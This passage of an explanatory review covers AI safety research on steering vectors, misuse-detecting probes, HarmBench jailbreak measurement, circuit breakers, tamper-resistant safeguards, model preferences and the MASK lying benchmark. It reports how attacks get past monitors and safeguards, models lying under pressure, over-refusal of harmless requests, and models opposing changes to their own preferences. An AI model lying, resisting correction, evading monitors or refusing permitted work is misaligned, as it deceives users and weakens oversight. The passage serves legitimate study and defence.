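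They added multiples of this vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how strongly the model favored the intended option over the other. The "steerability" is the slope of the line relating this preference to the multiple. If the preference rises from 1 to 4 over the full range, the slope is 3/3 = 1. A negative slope means the vector makes the model favor the intended option less.

Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs in every set of questions, and on almost half of the inputs in several sets. A developer who looked only at the average could therefore think that steering worked when it was making many answers worse. Often the vector had picked up something irrelevant. For example, some behaviors were easier to steer when the intended answer was labeled "B", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they made the vectors.

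Vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed, but less well on average. They carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem for safety work, which usually aims to produce behavior that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

Researchers may be able to spot bad vectors in advance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual differences point in nearly the same direction as the final vector, and when the activations for the two behaviors form separate clusters. The usual measure of agreement between directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. All four differences in the invented honesty example have a similarity of 0.99 with the reading vector, so that vector should steer well. A difference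 of (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of only 0.14. Another difficulty, raised in *SteerCheck* (2026), is that a vector can change a model's output in ways that have little to do with the concept it is labeled with.

Even when a vector is reliable, simply telling the model what to do may work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on two of Google's small Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The detection test measures how well a method identifies texts that contain a concept. Its score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering test, another model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero.

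| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT, the CAIS method | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was easily the best method for steering. The sparse autoencoders did badly, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would have expected, but so did LAT. A simpler method beat LAT on both tests: subtracting the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it.

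The comparison is somewhat unfair to LAT. Wu and colleagues paired texts at random, whereas Zou and colleagues had said that the method works best when the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept. Many of the concepts were also closer to particular words than to abstract ideas like honesty. The detection half of the test was easy, since a classifier that just counted words scored 0.914. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, based on further experiments with one of the same Gemma models.

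A jailbreak can override a prompt that tells a model to behave well, and AxBench does not measure this weakness. Zou and colleagues had found that asking Llama 2 to be truthful did not raise its TruthfulQA score, while changing its activations did. Steering may therefore be useful where prompts fail, but for ordinary control of a model, the evidence favors prompting and fine-tuning.

The most useful result in the table is that the probe was almost the best method at detection but one of the worst at steering. Similarly, in the 2023 paper, the direction that best identified pleasant scenarios had almost no effect on what the model wrote. A direction can therefore indicate a concept well enough for monitoring even if the model doesn't rely on that direction.

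### Probes in commercial models

AI companies have adopted the reading half of representation engineering, using probes to catch misuse. A probe adds only a small calculation because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed, whereas having another language model check every conversation can double the cost.

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simplest design, a linear probe that scores every token and takes the average, failed. If a prompt has 990 harmless tokens that score −1 and 10 harmful ones that score 10, the average is −0.89, which looks safe. Real prompts can run to a million tokens of code, so an attack hidden in one barely changes the average.

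The team's preferred design takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and reports the highest average, which in this example would be 10. They compared it with the plain probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor.

| Monitor | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed attacks rewritten as stories | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
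| Plain linear probe | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Preferred probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The preferred probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The best arrangement used both: the probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of the total, to Gemini. But the probe missed more than 40% of the attacks that a model had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

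Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a linear probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. It used less than a fortieth of the computation of a version that had a language model check everything. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and nobody found a single technique that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

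CAIS can take only part of the credit. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as one of five sources for linear probes, the earliest from 2016. Both companies also train their probes on examples labeled harmful or harmless, rather than using the label-free analysis that distinguished LAT.

Few companies use probes so far. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a practical obstacle. Commercial systems process pieces of many users' requests together, so the software has to keep track of whose activations are whose. The paper offers tools for this, including probes that can stop an answer partway through. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also lists computing overhead among the reasons for the limited use. Accuracy is another reason, especially in cybersecurity, where someone testing their own network and someone breaking into another person's may ask for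 almost the same thing.

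## Can a model be trained to resist misuse?

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou of CAIS and several colleagues, reported that text generated by a program could defeat the safeguards of leading chatbots. A developer can fix human-written jailbreaks one at a time, but a program can keep producing new ones.

Other researchers soon published more attacks and some defenses, but it was hard to tell which worked best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different test setups in earlier papers, with little overlap in the attacks they compared. Some papers scored an attack by searching the model's reply for set phrases, and with that method even the permitted length of the reply could change the success rate by up to 30%. Researchers had not agreed on a length, so success rates from different papers could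 not be reliably compared.

### HarmBench

HarmBench is CAIS's attempt at a common measure. It has 510 "behaviors", things most people would not want a public model to do. They cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. To write them, the team had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four AI companies and used the summary as a guide. The team left out requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as writing encryption code, which both ransomware and ordinary security software use.

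Of the 510 behaviors, 110 come with an image and 100 with a passage of background text. One passage profiles a voter, and the task is to write her a personal email claiming that a party stuffed ballot boxes. The team included such specific tasks because a model adds little danger if a search engine would do just as well. One researcher used Google to try 20 random tasks from each of two older collections and 20 from the HarmBench tasks with background text. The researcher could do about half of the older tasks but none of the HarmBench ones.

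The score is the attack success rate. For a behavior *y* and *N* attempts to get a model to show it,

attack success rate = (1/*N*) · Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

where *xᵢ* is the text of an attempt, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's reply, and *c* is 1 if the reply shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. For most behaviors, *c* is a language model that the team fine-tuned to make this judgment. It counts a reply as harmful if the model clearly tried to do the task, even if the program it wrote wouldn't run. Otherwise an incompetent model would look like a safe one, the confusion that "Safetywashing" later criticized in other benchmarks. As a result, a success rate shows how often a model's safeguards fail and not how much harm its answers could do.

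*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) checked several methods of scoring jailbreaks against human judgments. An attack's apparent success varied substantially with the method, and HarmBench's two-year-old classifier was still competitive.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a family of models, the larger ones were no harder to attack than the smaller ones, but resistance differed widely between families. This suggests that resistance depends on how a developer trains a model, and that it won't improve just because models get larger.

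HarmBench also tested a defense called R2D2, which trains a model to refuse while a program called GCG keeps updating a pool of attacks against it. GCG's attacks on the trained model succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant models. R2D2 helped much less against attacks unlike GCG, and it made the model somewhat worse at conversation.

### How circuit breakers work

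Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to prevent harmful outputs without training against particular attacks. People can ask for something harmful in endless ways, but an attack only succeeds if the model writes the harmful answer. Circuit breakers therefore act on the representations a model forms while it processes and writes harmful text, whatever the request looked like.

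Like the unlearning method RMU, this method trains a copy of the model against a frozen copy and needs two collections of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers. The team had a model without safeguards write these, then removed any that were too similar to HarmBench. The second contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. If a model already refused harmful requests well, the team added examples of refusals to the second collection so that it would keep refusing.

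1. The program runs a harmful passage through both copies and compares their activations at two layers, the 10th and the 20th. The penalty is the cosine similarity between them, cut off at zero:

   rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀))

2. It runs a harmless passage through both copies and measures the distance between their activations:

   retain loss = ‖*h* − *h*₀‖

3. It adds the two losses, each multiplied by a weight, and adjusts the copy in training to reduce the total. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the weights start at 10 for the rerouting loss and 0 for the retain loss, and move gradually to 5 and 5.

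Here *h* is the list of activations in the copy under training and *h*₀ is the list in the frozen copy. Suppose again that a layer has only two activations and that a harmful token gives (3, 4) in the frozen copy. Both copies start with the same numbers, so the cosine similarity and the loss are both 1. If training moves the activations to (5, 0), the loss falls to 0.6. It reaches zero at (4, −3), which is at right angles to the original. At (−3, −4) the cosine would be −1, but the cutoff would keep the loss at zero, because the aim is to make the new pattern unrelated to the old one and making it the opposite has no added benefit.

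When Zou and colleagues tried RMU's loss for this purpose, the training didn't converge. The cosine version doesn't use a random target, so researchers don't have to tune the target's size. Training with it took 150 steps and 20 minutes on a single chip.

Refusal training leaves the model able to write the dangerous answer, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still obtain it. A model with circuit breakers may start to comply and then produce gibberish, much as models trained with RMU did on hazardous topics. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when a circuit breaker has tripped, so that the developer can stop the answer and show the user an explanation instead.

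### What circuit breakers did to the success rates

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench requests, once with no attack and once with each of nine attacks that they had not used to train the circuit breakers. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, and included an R2D2 version of Mistral for comparison.

| Attack success rate | Mistral | Mistral with R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
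|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Worst of the ten | 95.0% | 68.7% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was trained against, but its worst result was far worse than theirs. This supports the decision not to train against particular attacks. Circuit breakers still depend on their training text. When the team trained them on only one type of harm, they worked well against that type and less reliably against others.

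The method also worked on image inputs and agents. A version of Mistral that accepts images complied with 91.0% of harmful requests when the team attacked it through the picture, and with 14.3% after they added circuit breakers. With an instruction to avoid harmful answers instead of circuit breakers, it complied with 96.2%. When the team forced a Llama 3 agent to begin a harmful action, such as sending a fraudulent email, it complied 82% of the time without circuit breakers and 14% with them.

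Llama 3 lost almost no ability. Its MMLU score fell from 65.6% to 65.0%, and its conversation score from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. The project fits CAIS's rule about general capabilities better than most of the organization's other projects do.

The training had a larger effect on how often the models refused harmless requests. On 500 such requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama 3's from 2.2% to 6.2%, or from 11 requests to 31. Zou and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%. But a company with millions of users would notice if its model refused another 4% of ordinary requests.

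A probe that reads activations and stops the answer could block many of the same attacks. In five of the tests, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded an average of 32.6% of the time with no extra defense, 6.8% with the better of two probes and 3.1% with circuit breakers, at the same rate of wrong refusals. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so the true gap between the two defenses may be wider. Developers can also use both. Gray Swan AI, a company that some of the researchers founded, combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations in a version of Llama 3 called Cygnet. Attacks on Cygnet succeeded an average of 0.8% of the time.

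### Later tests of circuit breakers

Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate with a stronger version of one of the ten tests. Zou and colleagues had measured 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3 on that test. They had also called this kind of attack "unrealistically strong", and someone typing into a hosted chatbot cannot carry it out. Schwinn accepted that the result might not carry over to more realistic attacks, but thought it suggested that the original figures were too optimistic. The result matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has all the access the attack needs.

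Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with a single request and reply. *D-Judge* (2026) tested five attacks that unfold over several turns. Circuit breakers lowered the attacks' average success rate on Llama 3 from 45.6% to 17.0%, a reduction of about 63%, compared with 90% in the original single-turn tests. Adding a second defense, which rewrites the model's replies before the user sees them, lowered it to 3.0%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also describes the evidence for circuit breakers as limited to selected models and attacks, and favors several layers of defense over a single one.

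Retraining is a more serious problem. Another CAIS team tested five kinds of retraining and found an average attack success rate of 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3 and 84.8% for Llama 3 with circuit breakers, so the defense did not protect the model once someone had changed its weights.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

That team was working on open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these trail the best commercial models by only 6 to 12 months. A developer can't monitor a downloaded model or take it back, and users can switch off any filter that comes with it. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights and must withstand people retraining the model to remove it.

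*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant to make models resist misuse by including tampering attacks in their training.

1. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is an unlearning step much like RMU.
2. The training program makes a temporary copy of the model and plays the attacker, retraining the copy on hazardous text for up to 64 steps.
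3. It measures how much the attack achieved at various points along the way.
4. It goes back to the original model and adjusts the weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping the model's behavior on harmless text close to what it was. It repeats this 750 times.

In symbols, the program looks for weights θ that minimize

λ₁ · average over attacks of *L*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · retain loss(θ)

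where attack(θ) is the model after retraining, *L* is low when the attack has failed, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals.

The choice of *L* turned out to be crucial. An obvious option is to make the attacked model as bad as possible at predicting hazardous text. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to disrupt only the start of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by maximizing the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

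entropy = −Σ *p* · log *p*

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, it is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. If entropy stays high throughout the attack, the model has learned nothing useful from it.

They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 retraining attacks in each field, usually of 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, CAIS's test of hazardous knowledge, before the attacks and on average after them. Random guessing would give 25%. The table also shows how TAR changed the MMLU score in unrelated subjects.

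| Field | WMDP, no defense | WMDP with RMU | WMDP with TAR | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

RMU's effect nearly vanished, while TAR's mostly survived. Retraining a TAR model for harmless purposes still worked, raising its economics scores by about five points without restoring much hazardous knowledge.

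The last column shows the main objection to using TAR in a product. The biology version lost 12.6 points in subjects unrelated to weapons, or about 30% of its advantage over guessing. Few developers would accept that, particularly if their competitors didn't have to. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After retraining, attacks on the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3.

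### How durable was TAR?

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google doubted that TAR was as durable as it seemed. They repeated three attacks from the original team's biology tests, five times each. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45%. In the repeated tests, scores varied widely from run to run, and the best run for each attack exceeded 60%, close to the score of a model with no defense.

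An average over many attacks hides this, and most of the attacks in the original tests were variations on a single approach. An average reasonably describes what happens to a typical user, but someone who wants to build a weapon can try several times and keep the model that works. Qi and colleagues also found that the newer of two published TAR models had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

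Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed part of this and revised their paper. They found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of hazardous text, and they retrained the models on cleaned data. They also found a software bug that had made their tests too similar to the training. After fixing it, they agreed that the results varied at 1,000 steps of retraining, but reported that TAR still held consistently at 500. In the revised paper, they lowered their claim of resistance from as many as 5,000 steps to "hundreds".

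This is a real result, but an attacker can get past it by doubling a small computing bill. Qi and colleagues wanted narrower claims, but didn't conclude that such work is pointless. They gave the example of burglar-resistant safes, for which one standard rating certifies only that a safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common tools. A safeguard with a rating like that could still be useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee.

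### Where these defenses stand now

The two sides have since moved closer together. Hendrycks and Steven Basart of CAIS co-wrote Casper and colleagues' 2026 review, as did Peter Henderson, who worked on the Princeton study. The review finds that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defense that withstands thousands of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives the figure of several hundred steps.

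Some attacks don't involve retraining. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, tested recent defenses on three benchmarks, including HarmBench. Attack success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, so some defenses held up fairly well in some tests.

The effect of removing hazardous text before training has lasted longer in tests, up to 10,000 steps in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues. Casper and colleagues suggest that tamper-resistance training might also work better if developers ran it for much longer or started it during the original training. But they say that methods applied after the original training may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) sets the goal that removing a safeguard should take nearly as much work as retraining the model in full,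 which no published defense has come close to achieving.

There is little evidence that commercial models other than Cygnet use circuit breakers. In a draft policy from February 2025, xAI (2025) listed them among safeguards it "may potentially utilize" for its Grok models, but did not say that Grok had them. Hendrycks was advising the company at the time. Later documents, including xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), have replaced the draft.

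Among open-weight developers, OpenAI has publicly done the most to address misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites its gpt-oss models as a major release that used some techniques for resisting tampering, among which it counts data filtering and defenses against jailbreaks. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the models for harmful purposes and reported that they still didn't reach its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test. The result is reassuring about those models, but it may only mean that they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. Casper and colleagues also note that the data filtering tried on gpt-oss proved ineffective.

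## What has the Center found about the values and honesty of AI systems?

CAIS's work on the values of AI systems grew out of a test of moral knowledge. ETHICS, which Hendrycks and several colleagues released in 2020, asks a model to predict how people would judge situations involving justice, well-being, duties, virtues and common sense. A high score shows that the model knows what most people consider wrong, but a model can know this and still act badly, so the test reveals little about how it will behave.

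MACHIAVELLI (2023) was an attempt to test how AI agents behave in 134 text adventure games, in which the player chooses what to do in each scene. Alexander Pan and colleagues used language models to label the scenes for harm, deception, power-seeking and other misconduct. Agents earn points by reaching a game's goals, and those trained only to score points tended to behave worse, so there was some trade-off between reward and ethical conduct. The researchers could reduce this trade-off, for example by telling a language model to act morally, though the agents then usually scored somewhat lower. However, an agent that lies to win a game, where nobody gets hurt, might not lie to a customer.

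### How to measure a preference

Both tests measure a model against human standards. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead examines whether language models have consistent preferences of their own. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

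They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool from psychology. It treats the value of an outcome as something that varies a little from one occasion to the next, and gives each outcome a mean μ and a variance σ². The chance that the language model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Here is an invented example.

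| Outcome | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| You receive $10,000 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| You receive a car | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| You receive a kayak | 0.0 | 0.16 |

For the money against the car, the difference in means is 0.6 and the square root of 0.36 is also 0.6, so their ratio is 1. Φ(1) is 84%, so the model should pick the money 84% of the time. It should pick the car over the kayak equally often, and the money over the kayak 98% of the time. If it usually picked the kayak over the money instead, its preferences would be circular and no set of means could fit them.

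A good fit is evidence that the preferences are mostly consistent. If they weren't, the Thurstonian model couldn't predict choices that weren't used to fit it, because it has only 1,000 adjustable numbers and 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs.

### Larger models are more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that a utility function fit the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options produced a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued gambles more consistently. For example, the value they gave to a 50% chance of $100 was closer to the average of the values they gave to $100 and to nothing.

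The team also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could predict the rankings from a model's activations, so the pattern probably doesn't exist only in the final answer of "A" or "B".

Some findings bear on whether people could keep control of AI systems. Larger models gave low rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, which is reassuring. But they were more opposed than smaller models to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that models resist such changes today.

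The paper concludes that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four subjects and found that the consistency held up. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back.

It is less clear whose preferences these are. A model that only predicted what a sensible person would answer would also be consistent. When Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to play various American politicians, it gave each one a recognizable ranking. Its preferences as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. Since one set of weights can produce many consistent rankings, the model's usual preferences may belong to a character it is playing,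 the default assistant. They would still matter, because most people use the default assistant.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results concern the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between, for example, saving some number of people in one country from terminal illness and saving a different number in another. For each group they fitted a curve to the value of saving *N* people:

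*U*(*N*) = *a* · ln *N* + *b*

The exchange rate between two groups is the number of lives in one group that a model values as much as one life in the other. The researchers reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model might deny these preferences if asked directly.

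The logarithm makes these ratios very sensitive to *a* and *b*. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 for both countries and that *b* is 1.15 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a value of 1.15, which equals the value of *e*^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, American lives. If a change of wording narrowed the gap in *b* from 1.15 to 0.35, the ratio would fall to about two. If *a* were 0.25, meaning that the number of people affected the model's choices half as much, the original gap would give a ratio of about 100. A high exchange rate can therefore come from a model that pays little attention to numbers, as well as from one that strongly favors a country.

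### Do the questions create the preferences?

Critics soon argued that the preferences came from how the researchers had worded the questions. One critic reran the published code and noticed that the original question left out what happens to the people in the other option, so a model could take it as a question about which piece of news is more welcome. The critic rewrote the options so that saving 600 Christians explicitly meant letting 500 Muslims die, and vice versa. With this wording, GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, showed much weaker preferences between religions and nationalities.

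The same critic doubted the finding of selfishness. GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more for "you" than for "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The model apparently did not always take "you" to mean an AI, so a high value for "you" is weak evidence that a model favors itself.

The paper's first author replied that the team had tried several phrasings of the terminal illness question and got very similar results. In the paper, Mazeika and colleagues also tested the rankings by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabeling the options, rewording the request and placing it within pages of computer code. The rankings stayed highly correlated. But none of these changes spelled out the consequences of each choice, as the critic had done. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes can also stay high while the small gaps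 between nationalities change.

The order of the options was a lesser problem. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when a model has to choose. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a habit of picking "A" into a 50–50 split, so the habit cannot explain why a model would consistently favor one country. Averaging also made the fitted rankings more accurate for a wide range of models.

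Forcing a choice does affect the results, however. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a four-point scale, on which GPT-4o had to favor one side, with a five-point scale that had a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o favored some nationalities on the four-point scale but consistently valued lives equally when it could choose the midpoint. The preference is real in that it appears whenever the model has to break a tie, as an automated system that allocates scarce medical care might have to. But favoring a nationality to break a tie is much milder than being willing to let ten people die to save one.

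Most people also use a model with instructions and a conversation already in place, not with a bare question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reran a smaller version of the test in five such settings, collecting 122,500 answers from each model. It argues that the setting changes a model's preferences. "When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives" adds the objection that a preference a model reliably states may not motivate it to act.

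Researchers can test this by changing the preference inside the model. *Do bots feel bad?*, a 2026 review by Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in activation space that tracked which tasks a model preferred. Shifting the activations of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model along this direction could make it choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. The same intervention had no effect on a larger Qwen model, and deleting the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged. Gilg and colleagues had therefore found at most part of the mechanism behind the models' choices.

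There is good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently when researchers ask in one particular way. The exchange rates are much less reliable and are not a sound basis for predicting what a model would do in an emergency.

### Political leanings

*Utility Engineering* also has models choose between 150 policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. Mazeika and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with those Llama 3.3 produced when simulating more than 30 political figures and party averages. The rankings differed mainly along a left-right political axis. The models' own rankings clustered tightly, in line with earlier reports that their answers lean left.

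The researchers then tried to replace one model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to settle a public question. They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income, and randomly assigned each person to the Democrats or the Republicans. Llama 3.3 then voted as each of the six. If four preferred option A, the target for that question was a 67% chance of answering "A". The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, toward about 10,000 such targets, with a second loss that kept its activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

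On new questions, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly shrank. This shows that fine-tuning can change a whole ranking, not just the answers in the training set. The assembly is the weak part, because its six citizens only voted, without hearing evidence or arguing as real assemblies do. One language model supplied all their opinions, so the training replaced the smaller model's values with another model's guess about what Americans think.

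By 2026 CAIS had turned to a less obvious kind of bias. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request about matched topics from the left and right, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered a more careful critique of particular practices. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, so the bias only appears when the two are compared.

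An AI judge gives each model two scores. For sentiment consistency, it compares the tone and framing of both answers, using a list of 38 techniques. For helpfulness consistency, it rates how fully the model answered each request. A model that hedges on everything does well on the first score and badly on the second, while one that writes whatever propaganda the user wants does the opposite.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
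|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after the new training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The second score's name is misleading because the score averages the ratings of separate answers. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other could score the same as one that half helped both.

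The training rewards the model for helpful answers to some prompts. For others, it multiplies a score for balance by a score for helpfulness, so even a neutral refusal gets no reward. About 500 prompts of each kind were enough for Qwen, a small model, to outperform every commercial model in the comparison. The result is less impressive than it looks because the training used the same list of techniques as the test.

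More encouragingly, the training also affected things it had not targeted. Phan and colleagues reran the exchange-rate test and found that Qwen now valued lives more equally across racial groups, religions and political orientations. The size of that change is uncertain because exchange rates are so sensitive to wording, but results from a test with different prompts moved in the intended direction.

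Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistency, so a model could treat Obama and Reagan equally, count as unbiased, and still be wrong about both. The two presidents also had different records, so a fair critic need not be equally harsh about them.

### Lying and being wrong

Honesty is similarly hard to define, because a model that gives a false answer may be lying or may not know the right one. Tests such as TruthfulQA mostly measure what a model knows. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate lying from ignorance by first finding out what the model believes. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief and the model intends someone to accept it as true.

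MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private. Each begins with a fact that a model could misstate, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test then goes as follows:

1. The model gets a prompt that puts it under pressure to state something false. It might have to write a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
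3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each answer supports.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

A model has lied if it puts the rate at 11% when asked neutrally but below 5% in the press statement. If it believes the rate was 4% and says so both times, it is honest but inaccurate. MASK does not count a lie when the model dodges the question under pressure or gives inconsistent answers without pressure.

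*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarizes the six types of prompt. One type involves well-known facts, and another gives the model private information and encourages it to tell the user something else. The other four involve standing by an earlier falsehood, inventing statistics, continuing a misleading draft and writing disinformation on request.

These are the lying rates that Ren and colleagues published in March 2025, from lowest to highest:

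| Model | Share of examples in which it lied |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
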